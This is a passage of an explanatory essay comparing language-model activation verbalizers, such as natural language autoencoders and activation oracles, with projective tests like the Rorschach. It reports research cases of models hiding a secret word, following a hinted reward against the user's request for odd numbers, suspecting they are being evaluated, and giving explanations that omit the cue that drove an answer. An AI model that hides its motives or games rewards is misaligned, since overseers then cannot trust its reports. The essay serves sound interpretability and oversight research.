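# Judging whether a language model's description of an injected activation is evidence about that activation

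## What projective tests and activation descriptions have in common

A language model handles text as long lists of numbers, which people cannot read. In recent years, researchers have tried to interpret these lists by copying one from a model, inserting it into a model (often a copy of the same one) and asking for a description. The description is usually fluent and specific. It may reflect what the numbers encode, or the model may have written much the same thing whatever numbers it received. Psychologists faced a similar problem in the twentieth century with projective tests, in which a person interprets an inkblot or an ambiguous picture and a clinician treats the answer as a sign of the person's character.

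In the Rorschach, the best known of these tests, a psychologist shows someone a card with a symmetrical inkblot and asks what it looks like. The answer may reveal something about the person, but a great many people see a bat in the first card, so that answer probably has more to do with the blot than with the person.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable case from a language model. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and copied the model's activation at the line break. They gave this activation to a second copy of the model, trained to write descriptions, which produced several short paragraphs about a comic verse with a rabbit in the punchline. Claude Opus 4.6 completed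 the couplet with "rabbit". The description also quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket, though the prompt contained nothing of the kind. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives that phrase as its example of an invented detail.

### Activations and injection

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes the numbers attached to every token. An activation is the vector, or ordered list, of numbers that the model holds at one layer and one token position, with no labels for what the numbers represent. The model mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, so the activation at the end of a line can contain information about the whole line, and perhaps about what the model will write next.

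Injection, also known as patching, means putting a vector from elsewhere into a model's internal computation during a run. The experimenter can overwrite the vector already there or add to it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, add. Their prompt contains placeholder tokens and an ordinary question, for instance whether the sentiment is positive, and at each placeholder they compute

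h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where h is the activation that the model has already computed at the placeholder, v is the vector they inject, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. Dividing v by its own length and multiplying by the length of h makes the two equally long, so that vectors from different sources all arrive at a comparable strength. The model then answers the question with the changed activation in place.

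The vector can be a difference between recorded activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded the activations of Claude Opus 4.1 on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt to get a vector for "all caps". Lindsey then injected the vector and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. The model answered that it did and connected the thought with loudness or shouting.

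Every such experiment involves a target model, whose activation the researcher wants to understand, and a verbalizer, which receives the activation and writes the description. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses the terms in this sense. In Lindsey's experiment, one model fills both roles. In the rabbit case, the verbalizer was a copy of the target model that had been trained further. The verbalizer can also come from a different model family.

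### Projective tests and the projective hypothesis

*The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques* (Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb, 2000) reviewed three of the projective instruments that clinicians used most. The Rorschach Inkblot Test, which the Swiss psychiatrist Hermann Rorschach published in 1921, has ten cards, five in black and white and five with colour. Psychologists can score the answers for more than a hundred characteristics, including what the person saw, whether the answer took in the whole blot or only part of it, and whether colour, shading or apparent movement prompted it. In the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT), which Henry Murray and Christiana Morgan developed at Harvard in the 1930s, the person looks at pictures of ambiguous social situations and tells a story about each, including what led up to the scene, what the characters are thinking and how it turns out. For human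 figure drawings, the examiner asks the test-taker to draw a person and, in one common version, then to draw another of the opposite sex.

All three rest on what psychologists call the projective hypothesis, which holds that people draw on their own personality to make sense of something ambiguous, so an interpreter can infer their personality from their answers. As Lilienfeld and colleagues point out, this assumes less than Freud's theory of projection, in which people defend themselves by attributing their own unwelcome impulses to others. Laboratory studies gave Freud's theory little support. The tests assume only that people's needs and experiences tend to influence what they see, which is not very controversial.

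Inferring personality from a person's answer is the controversial step. Personality may well influence the answer, but so do the picture, the instructions and the person's vocabulary, so a reader may not be able to recover the personality from it. In drawing tests, a lack of artistic skill can look like illness. Similarly, injecting a vector can certainly change what a model writes, but whether a reader can tell from the writing what the vector encoded is a separate and harder question.

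Much of the appeal of both practices is the promise of access to what the subject cannot or will not report. Murray wrote in 1943 that people usually leave the TAT unaware of having given the psychologist "an X-ray picture of his inner self", and Lemov (2011) used the image in the title of a history of the projective test movement, *X-Rays of Inner Worlds*. Proponents of the tests claimed privileged access to conflicts and impulses that the respondent is not conscious of. Li and colleagues also use the word "privileged", for information about a model that a researcher can get by inspecting its internal states but not by prompting it. A description that only restates the input text provides no privileged information, even if it is accurate, because the researcher already has the text.

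### Two ways to map one practice onto the other

The parallel between the two practices can run in two directions, and the direction matters a good deal.

The activation can be compared to the respondent's personality, and the request for a description to the inkblot. The request is vague enough to allow almost any answer, and the hidden activation shapes the answer. If projection works, the description reveals the activation.

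Suppose instead that the activation corresponds to the inkblot and the verbalizer to the respondent. The verbalizer can only partly decode the activation and fills in the rest from its own training. If projection works here, the description is evidence about the verbalizer, and it would be a mistake to read it as a report on the target model.

| Part of the projective test | Activation as personality | Activation as inkblot |
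|---|---|---|
| Hidden thing that shapes the answer | The activation | The verbalizer's own knowledge and habits |
| Ambiguous stimulus | The prompt that asks for a description | The activation |
| What the answer reveals, if projection works | The state of the target model | The verbalizer |

Psychologists who gave these tests wanted people to project, because they hoped to learn about the person describing the inkblot. Projection is a problem for someone evaluating activation descriptions, at least when the activation plays the role of the inkblot, because the description may reflect the model's own tendencies rather than the activation.

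Li and colleagues give the example of a target model that processes a text mentioning a person called Alice. The verbalizer, given the activation, names her country of origin. The country might come from knowledge about Alice that the target model added while processing the text, or the activation might carry little more than her name, with the verbalizer supplying the country from its own knowledge. When both models know the same facts, the answer is the same either way. Li and colleagues therefore built a task on which the two models had different knowledge, and found that descriptions often reflected the verbalizer's. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) report a related finding in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. Large open-source models could detect an injection even when they could not reliably name its content, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete concepts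 such as "apple".

Other results fit better with comparing the activation to a personality. Karvonen and colleagues took activations from models that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) to hint at a secret word, such as "tree", without ever saying it. The verbalizer could sometimes name the word even though the prompts did not contain it. It probably wasn't just repeating a habitual answer that happened to be right, because there were twenty of these models, each with its own word, and the same answer every time could be right about only one of them.

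The rabbit description is harder to judge. The verbalizer may have recovered a plan from the activation, or it may have guessed the rhyme from traces of "carrot" and "grab it", which the activation presumably also carried. To try to settle this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description, changing the rabbit to a mouse, the carrots to cheese and "habit" to "house". They converted both versions into activations with a companion model they had trained for that purpose, then added the difference between the two to the target model's activation at the line break. When the addition was strong enough, the target model stopped ending the couplet on "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, although the intervention succeeded only about half the time.

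That is good evidence that the description's wording corresponds to something inside the model that can affect the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the original activation held a plan, because a strong push towards "mouse" might change the ending even if the model had planned nothing. Earlier researchers found this kind of planning in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, on the same couplet, which makes a plan more plausible here too.

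Both mappings can also hold within a single description. For example, when a text refers to a historical dynasty, the description might name a king of that dynasty whom the text never mentions. The dynasty plausibly came from the activation and the king from the verbalizer. The evaluator therefore has to find out which mapping holds for each claim in the description.

### The dispute over projective tests

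Psychologists argued for decades over whether projective tests reveal personality. Lilienfeld and colleagues assessed each index, a score that a psychologist derives from the responses, instead of judging whole tests. They counted an index as empirically supported if several rigorous studies by independent research groups found that it was consistently related to a specific symptom, disorder, behaviour or trait. Requiring independent groups guards against a flaw in one laboratory's procedure that recurs whenever that laboratory repeats the study.

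The great majority of Rorschach indexes failed, along with most TAT scoring systems and every isolated sign in figure drawings. The Rorschach indexes that passed included a measure of thought disorder, a scale that predicts treatment outcome, a scale of dependency, and the use of odd wording and poorly fitting answers as signs of schizophrenia and borderline personality disorder. For the TAT, a scoring system for the need for achievement passed, as did a system for rating how the stories portray people and relationships, though only for certain purposes. For figure drawings, only some global ratings passed, such as overall quality, when used to tell disturbed people from healthy ones.

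One of the failures shows why the criteria were so strict. A therapist named Drachnik reviewed fifteen years of children's drawings. Of the 43 children whom others had identified as sexually abused, 14 had drawn a protruding tongue, compared with 2 of the 194 other clients. Drachnik wondered whether the children were unconsciously communicating the abuse. Two other studies compared abused children with other children at mental health clinics and found almost no difference in how often they drew protruding tongues.

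Published studies also made the tests look better than unpublished ones did. In studies of child sexual abuse, the average difference between abused and comparison groups was 0.51 standard deviations in published work and 0.24 in unpublished work. Even for the indexes that passed, Lilienfeld and colleagues called the supporting evidence provisional and insufficient to justify routine clinical use.

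Woike and McAdams, in *TAT-Based Personality Measures Have Considerable Validity*, complained that the review was slanted and pointed to four decades of research on the motives for achievement, power and intimacy. People whose TAT stories score high on achievement, for instance, tend to take moderate risks, delay gratification and do well in business. In a reply printed with their letter, Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb noted that they had accepted the achievement measures. They disputed how strongly the scores relate to real-world achievement, citing average correlations of .19 and .22 with two classes of it (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

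*The Status of the Rorschach in Clinical and Forensic Practice* (2005), an official statement by the Society for Personality Assessment, argues that the Rorschach is about as reliable and valid as other accepted personality tests. It cites a review by a panel under the statistician Robert Rosenthal, who had done no earlier research on the tests. The panel found an average correlation with outside criteria of .29 for the Rorschach and .30 for the MMPI, a widely used questionnaire. The statement also lists a 2003 reply to the critics by Hibbard, who argued that Lilienfeld and colleagues had left out some of the evidence, got other parts wrong, and understated the case for the Rorschach and the TAT.

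The two sides do disagree, but less than their tone suggests. Rosenthal's panel sampled published studies, and Lilienfeld and colleagues suspected that published studies report inflated validity. Publication bias may also have raised the questionnaire's figure, so the comparison could still hold if both figures were lower. A respectable average over many Rorschach scores is also compatible with most of the individual scores being poor. The Society for Personality Assessment itself wrote that a test's validity depends on how it is used. It conceded that the Rorschach's common depression index fails to identify people whom an interview diagnoses with major depression, and said that deciding from the Rorschach alone whether a past event such as abuse took place is indefensible.

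So both sides tied validity to a particular score and a particular use, and activation descriptions should be judged the same way rather than as valid or invalid in general. A verbalizer might be quite dependable about the language of a text but hopeless at describing a hidden goal, so success at the first task would be poor evidence of success at the second.

### Where the analogy fails

Researchers who work with activations have several advantages over clinicians who use projective tests. They can choose the state they ask the model to describe. When Lindsey injects the "all caps" vector, the model's reply can be compared with a known right answer, whereas no psychologist can install a personality and then check whether the Rorschach detects it. Researchers can also randomize which vector they inject, or whether they inject one at all, while keeping everything else about the trial the same.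 And they can repeat a trial many times on a model that carries no memory from one trial to the next, while a person would remember having seen the card before.

Psychologists did manage a modest version of this. In the late 1940s David McClelland gave the TAT to undergraduates at different stages of hunger or anxiety, and, as Lemov recounts, their stories changed predictably with their states. This may help explain why the achievement scoring system from this research is one of the few that Lilienfeld and colleagues accepted. But experimenters can test only temporary states this way, because they cannot change a student's character.

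These advantages have limits. The experimenter chooses the label for an injected vector, but a vector labeled "all caps" contains everything that differed between two prompts, which may include more than capital letters. Thousands of repeats on one verbalizer are not independent replications, since they share that verbalizer's tendencies. Most important, the right answer is known only for states that somebody injected. An auditor who wants to know whether a model suspects it is being tested is in a position much closer to the clinician's, because the activation arose by itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot check descriptions of such activations against the truth. They checked instead that signs of suspicion appeared more often in test transcripts than in ordinary use, and less often once they had made the tests more realistic.

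In one respect, activation descriptions are weaker evidence than the analogy suggests. A Rorschach test is supposed to reveal the personality of the person who answers it, but a verbalizer may be a different model from the target, or a copy changed by further training. This leaves more room for the verbalizer's own knowledge to get into the description.

The case for applying the psychologists' standards to activation descriptions therefore rests on the likeness between the two problems, not on a protocol validated for activations. Giving projective tests to AI models is a separate practice, which aims to assess the personality of a model or a simulated character and involves no injected activation. *GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with newly generated inkblots and pictures, and *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*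 (Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues, 2026) did it with TAT cards. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) is closer in method, because it checks the reliability and validity of questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality that researchers give to language models. The closest thing to a call for such checks on activation descriptions comes from Li and colleagues, who concluded from their own experiments that the field needs benchmarks and controls that can separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's.

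## Choosing the elicitation method and stating the claim

Before collecting descriptions, an evaluator has to decide how to elicit them and what claim they are meant to support. The method matters because each one gives the verbalizer material for a description even when the activation contributes little. A prompt can presuppose part of the answer, and training can teach a stock form of description. The claim matters because "this is about a rabbit" might refer to the target model's input, the text it predicts will come next, or what causes its next word. Evidence for one of these claims may not be evidence for the others.

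### Untrained patching

The simplest method uses an ordinary language model as the verbalizer, with no extra training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) presents this method as a general recipe. The experimenter runs the target model on a source prompt and copies the activation at one token and one layer, the source layer. The experimenter then runs the verbalizer on a second text, the interpretation prompt, and replaces the activation of a placeholder token with the copied one at a chosen layer. This layer is called the "target layer", although it belongs to the verbalizer. The verbalizer carries on from that layer and writes a continuation. An optional mapping function can transform the copied activation before it is inserted, which helps when the two models differ.

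The interpretation prompt determines what kind of answer the model gives. To ask for a country's largest city, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the prompt "The largest city in x" and patched the activation of the word "States", from a text mentioning the United States, over the x. To get an open-ended description, they put examples before the placeholder. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) gives one such prompt, which describes Syria as a country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio as an American actor and Samsung as a South Korean electronics company, then leaves a space for the injected activation. When the source text was "Diana, Princess of Wales", the last word's activation from the first two layers produced "Country in the United Kingdom". Activations from layers 4 and 5 produced a royal title, and the one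 from layer 6 produced a description of Diana herself. This suggests that the model pieces the name together over its first few layers.

Both prompts supply much of the answer. After three names with encyclopedia-style descriptions, a language model will probably write a fourth whatever vector it receives. With the largest-city prompt, the activation needs to carry only "United States", since the verbalizer can supply New York from its own knowledge. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the patch can add information, so a correct answer shows only that the verbalizer can get from the activation to the answer. They also scored patching generously, counting a trial as correct if any target layer produced the right answer within twenty tokens, whereas the trained classifier they compared it with was scored on a single prediction. On naming a company's chief executive,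 patching scored 48% and the classifier 5%, and some of that gap may come from the extra attempts.

*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses the same idea with a different prompt. The user's message is a placeholder repeated five times, and the experimenters begin the model's reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". At layer 3 of LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, they overwrite all five placeholders with the activation, and the model finishes the reply. Because this opening presupposes a message, the model is unlikely to answer that it found nothing.

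Chen and colleagues noticed that the model often kept writing past the point where the activation had anything to contribute, and they proposed a score for each word of the description:

score = P(word | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

If the description is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may encode only the mountain's name. Once the model has written that name, the rest of the sentence is about as likely without the activation as with it, so those words score near zero while "Mount Everest" scores high. But a low score does not prove that the idea was missing from the activation. Even if the activation did encode tourism, the words would score low if the model would have written them anyway.

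### Trained question-answering

An untrained model has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and it often handles one badly. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the steps. An off-the-shelf language model writes a control prompt meant to give the target model an attribute, along with questions and answers about that attribute. The researchers record the target model's activations on the prompt, then fine-tune the verbalizer to produce the written answer when it receives the activations and the question. In one training example, a user asks the assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions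 quantum paradoxes.

The Activation Oracles of Karvonen and colleagues extend this recipe to more varied training data. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, write the injection step in a slightly more general form than the one given earlier:

r′ = r + s · ‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖

Here h is the target model's activation and r is the verbalizer's own. The new term s is a steering coefficient that sets the strength of the injection and is 1 by default. The injection uses only the direction of h, so if the length of h also carried information, such as how strongly the target model represented an idea, the verbalizer could not report it.

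LatentQA replaced r instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried that, the activations at the placeholders grew during training, about 20-fold when they injected after the first layer and 100,000-fold after the second. Adding a rescaled vector avoids this growth because two vectors of equal length that point in unrelated directions sum to one about 1.4 times as long, which isn't unusual for later layers. But addition isn't essential to the method. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the same researchers replaced the activation with a vector scaled by a constant.

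They trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

| Training task | Examples | Typical question | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | The instructions given to the target model |
| Classification | 336,000 | Is this sentiment positive? | Labels on seven existing datasets |
| Context prediction | 600,000 | Can you predict the previous 12 tokens? | The text around the activation |

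In nearly all of these examples, researchers can look up the right answer in the text, so the verbalizer is trained mostly to describe text. Context prediction makes up 60% of the examples, and it directly rewards text inversion or a plausible guess at the neighbouring words. This tendency can persist after further training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some verbalizers on two or three million examples of a similar task before teaching them to answer questions. On one evaluation, those verbalizers tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question.

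The question put to the verbalizer can also suggest an answer. To test for the secret words described earlier, Karvonen and colleagues asked "What is the secret word in this text?", which presupposes that there is one. Torrielli and colleagues found that generic words such as "secret" drew probability away from the right answer. In a test of whether a model had inferred the user's gender, the prompt allowed only "Male" or "Female", so a verbalizer that learned nothing from the activation could still be right about half the time. Karvonen and colleagues also note that they did not train the verbalizer to express uncertainty, and that it often answers when its confidence is low.

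Question-answering has one advantage for an evaluator worried that the verbalizer's answers come from its own knowledge rather than the activation. Karvonen and colleagues trained their verbalizers on the original model and applied them to fine-tuned copies, so the verbalizer's weights contained nothing about which secret word a particular copy had learned.

### Natural language autoencoders

A researcher who doesn't know what to ask can use a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the method behind the rabbit description. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it, and here the compressed form is English text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made two modified copies of the target model. In the first, the verbalizer, they scale an activation, put it where a word's embedding (its initial vector) would normally go, and use a fixed prompt to request four or five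 short snippets describing it. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It turns the description into a vector meant to match the original activation.

Training tries to minimize the loss

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and those that lead to better reconstructions earn more reward. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeated the recipe on the open model Qwen3-8B with eight descriptions per activation.

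The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

with h̄ the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the squared error is 30% of what the average alone would give, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. A good score does not mean that the description is true, a problem taken up later with the checking of separate claims.

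The loss doesn't require readable English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, and some early runs degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose. They therefore added a warm start, for which they cut off ordinary texts at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the number of texts as about 500,000. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. They then used reinforcement learning, with a penalty on the verbalizer for drifting from the warm start. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains that the penalty compares the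 verbalizer's probabilities for the next word with those it had after the warm start, so the verbalizer has to trade better reconstruction against keeping its original style.

The warm start is also the source of the ready-made answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude for the features that a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text stops, rather than for a plain summary. They suggested categories such as genre and expected continuations, and required the last item to describe the end of the text. They write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness". The rabbit description follows this template closely, opening with the kind of poem and closing with the final token and what that token "sets up". A sentence about what comes next would probably have appeared whether or not Claude Opus 4.6 had planned anything, so only the content of that sentence can count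 as evidence of a plan. Imitating another model's guesses in the warm start was typically enough to reach an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, roughly half the final score.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an answer to a question. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English prompt, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. If they had asked whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, a question-answering verbalizer could have guessed yes from the question. The NLA has a real advantage here because its fixed prompt gives no hint of Russian. But the NLA's verbalizer can still draw on its own knowledge. In one audit, they built the NLA from the model they were auditing, which had learned from synthetic documents about a fictitious study of biases in AI training. The NLA's training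 texts left the study out, but its starting weights already contained knowledge of it. When the descriptions named the study, the name could in principle have come from those weights.

### Concept injection

In the three methods above, the experimenter takes an activation that arose while the target model read something and tries to find out what it encodes. Concept injection starts from a known concept. For the systematic trials in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey chose 50 words at random. For each word, he prompted the model with "Tell me about [word]", recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average activation for other words. The resulting vector roughly represents how a word such as "dust" differs from words in general.

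Lindsey multiplied this vector by an injection strength, usually 2 or 4, and added it to the model's activations at one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In the prompt, Lindsey first told the model that researchers can inject thoughts into it and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued throughout the reply.

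This prompt supplies words that the model can use in its answer. Lindsey warns that remarks about a thought feeling intense or out of place may be embellishments that the prompt encouraged. When he left out the explanation and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injection. The vector can also supply words, because a strong enough "dust" vector makes a model more likely to write "dust" in almost any context. Even when Lindsey injected random vectors and reversed concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, the model sometimes reported a thought and named things like "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania".

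### Four claims that a description might support

Anthropic announced NLAs as a way to understand what Claude "is thinking". Readers could interpret that in several ways, so an evaluator needs to choose one interpretation in advance. For example, the evaluator could write down any of four claims about the rabbit description.

| Claim | What it would say about the couplet |
|---|---|
| (a) What text the target read | The prompt contains a playful verse in which someone grabs a carrot |
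| (b) What the target knows or infers beyond the text | The target has worked out that "rabbit" would suit the next line |
| (c) Which state drives its behaviour | That expectation makes the target end the line with "rabbit" |
| (d) The model notices its own state | The target can tell that it has "rabbit" in mind |

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) similarly distinguishes truths about the input, truths determined by the hidden state, and truths about the model's whole process, such as what the model intends. Denamganaï points out that only truths about the input can be checked without access to what the model knows, and that people who monitor models mostly care about the process.

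### Construct validity

When psychologists tried to set standards for publishing tests, they worked out why evidence for one kind of claim doesn't support another. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes four types of validity that a committee of the American Psychological Association had distinguished, each of which needs its own type of research and interpretation.

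Predictive and concurrent validity are both judged against a criterion, an independent measure of what the tester wants to know. The tester correlates test scores with the criterion in the same people. The criterion is measured at about the same time as the test for concurrent validity and later for predictive validity, as when scores on an aptitude test for pilots are compared with how the candidates later fly. Content validity depends on whether the test's items are a fair sample of the subject, as in a school examination.

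Construct validity is for cases where no single criterion settles the matter. For example, nobody can look up a person's true level of anxiety and compare it with a test score. Cronbach and Meehl proposed that the tester state a theory of what anxiety is, how it relates to other traits and what observable results it should lead to, and then check those predictions. They called this web of relations a nomological network, or "lawful network" in Trochim's translation (*The Nomological Network*). The idea is directly relevant here because Meehl and his colleague R. C. Challman first formulated construct validity while considering how the committee's recommendations would apply to projective techniques.

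Claim (a) has a criterion, since the evaluator can compare the description with the prompt. An experimenter can sometimes create one for claim (b), for example by fine-tuning a new fact into the target model. Claims (c) and (d) generally have none and need a network of predictions. A verbalizer could therefore describe thousands of prompts correctly without testing (c), because those successes show only that the descriptions match the texts and don't depend on what the target model does with the information.

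A network of predictions can also fit more than one construct. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their NLA could detect when a model suspects it is being tested. Besides making the comparisons described earlier, they steered the model towards and away from the idea of being tested, and the descriptions shifted accordingly. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state encoding the artificial look of a prompt, or the format of a benchmark, would respond to all these manipulations in the same way. So the results support the existence of some state that tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but they don't establish that it is a belief about being tested. The NLA also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. This slightly favours Šekrst and Geld's reading, though two cases prove little. A better test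 would include conversations in which evaluation is the topic but the model has no reason to think it is being evaluated.

Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### One activation, four claims

Claim (a) is the easiest to refute for the couplet, because the evaluator only has to find something in the description that isn't in the prompt. The carrot and the playful verse match the prompt. The description also gives "rabbit" as the final token of the text, which is false because the line ends with "grab it". Under claim (b), however, "rabbit" is the most interesting part of the description, because the model went on to write it. An evaluator who hadn't chosen a claim beforehand could call the word a discovery if it matched the model's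 next line and a harmless mistake about the text if it didn't.

The rival explanation for claim (b) is that the verbalizer inferred the rhyme. To test this, the evaluator needs a case where the text stays the same but the target predicts a different word. One way would be to fine-tune a copy of the target to reliably complete this couplet with another word, then give its activation to the unchanged verbalizer. If the descriptions mention a rabbit as often as before, that is strong evidence against the claim, because the verbalizer is probably inferring the rabbit from the carrot and the sound of the line. It would not fully refute the claim, since the fine-tuned model might still represent "rabbit" as an option that it then rejects. Checking whether the new word appears in the descriptions would help settle this.

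Testing claim (c) requires an intervention on the target model. If the evaluator changes the part of the activation that the description supposedly captures, and the model still ends on "rabbit" as often as it does after an irrelevant change of the same size, the claim fails for that layer and method. The existing evidence is mixed. The mouse edit described earlier often changed the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried a more precise test, replacing the whole activation with one reconstructed from the mouse version of the description, but this did not change Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same test consistently produced "mouse" at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan in Opus may sit mainly at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction was too poor. Any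 of these may be right, but an evaluator who had chosen overwriting as the decisive test would have had to record a failure for Opus.

The irrelevant change needs to be chosen carefully. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied models that answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. This cue made them choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, though their explanations seldom mentioned it. He then looked for a direction in the activations that carried the cue and might influence the explanation. In one model, he found one that recovered the cue almost perfectly and shifted the explanation more than a random direction did. But when he scrambled the labels recording which cue each question contained and fitted a new direction by the same procedure, it reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. Most of the apparent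 influence therefore did not depend on which cue the question contained, which a comparison with random directions alone would not have shown.

For the couplet, the equivalent control would be to edit something unrelated in the description, such as the white jacket, pass both versions through the same reconstructor, and add the difference at matched strength. If "rabbit" disappears just as often, the loss of the rhyme is weak evidence of a plan. The appearance of "mouse" needs a separate explanation, because the edit put that word into the description and might have made the model more likely to write it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognized this problem and ran another experiment partly to address it. The system prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description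 brought back odd numbers, and did so more effectively than a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked merely by promoting the words of the answer. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state is causally connected to the choice, but they note that it could be a representation of the instructions or a disposition to give a certain output, rather than the belief that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer. Eftekharizadeh's result is another reason to use a stricter control than a random vector.

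The NLA's description is not evidence for or against claim (d), because it comes from a separate copy of the model with its own training, and the target produces no report about itself. To test the claim, the evaluator has to ask the target, before it writes the second line, whether it has already selected a word. Even the answer "rabbit" would be weak evidence, because the target could work out the rhyme when asked, as a person reading the first line could.

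Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness that make the claim easier to refute. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That influence must run inside the model, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state, beyond just being inclined to say a word. For the couplet, the evaluator could shift the plan from "rabbit" to "mouse" and ask again. If the completed rhyme changes and the report doesn't, the report does not depend on the plan. If the report changes only after the model has written "mouse", the model may be reading its own output. Lindsey saw this happen with "amphitheaters". The model denied detecting anything, wrote the word mid-sentence, and then reported that it had noticed an injected thought. The last condition is the hardest to test. Lindsey approached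 it indirectly, by asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought rather than what it was thinking about, and he says he did not demonstrate it.

### Settings to fix before the run

After writing down the claim, the evaluator should also fix the layer, the prompt and the injection strength, because results can depend heavily on them. On one model that Torrielli and colleagues tested, the verbalizer named the secret word 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the target model and 41% with those from three-quarters of the way through. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could move a question-answering verbalizer's score by about ten percentage points in either direction. An evaluator who tries several layers and wordings and reports the best result gives the default answer several chances to be right.

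Trying several settings is reasonable if the evaluator does so on separate data. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-keeping task and chose between them on a validation set. Eftekharizadeh goes further and forbids choosing a layer on the grounds that the intervention works there. He picks the layer on development data, by how well its activations represent the cue, and then analyses the test data once. If he finds no trace of a state at that layer, he concludes only that it is "not established", since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. In the audit with the fictitious study, descriptions from NLAs trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the idea of known biases in AI training, while descriptions from those trained two-thirds of the way through named individual biases but never mentioned that idea.

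## Measuring what the model says without the state

After fixing the claim and the settings, an evaluator still needs to know how often the verbalizer would write the same description if the state were absent. Suppose a verbalizer reports a hidden goal for nine out of ten models that have one. If it also reports a hidden goal for nine out of ten models that have none, its reports are not evidence that a model has a hidden goal.

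### Popular answers and the Barnum effect

Hermann Rorschach built a rough version of this check into his test. He called an answer Popular if at least one person in three gave it to the same card. One example is the bat that many people see in the first card. The psychologist John Exner kept this threshold in his Comprehensive System, which was first published in 1974 and became the usual way of scoring the test in the United States.

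Which answers count as Popular depends on who takes the test. *Introduction to the JPA Special Supplement on International Reference Samples* (Shaffer, Erdberg and Meyer, 2007) describes a study of 240 Japanese adults, 35% of whom saw a musical instrument in the sixth card. That answer is not on Exner's list, so a clinician who relied on the list would have mistaken a common response for a personal one. No single answer to the ninth or tenth card was given by as many as one in three of the adults. A list of one language model's habitual answers may be just as misleading about another model.

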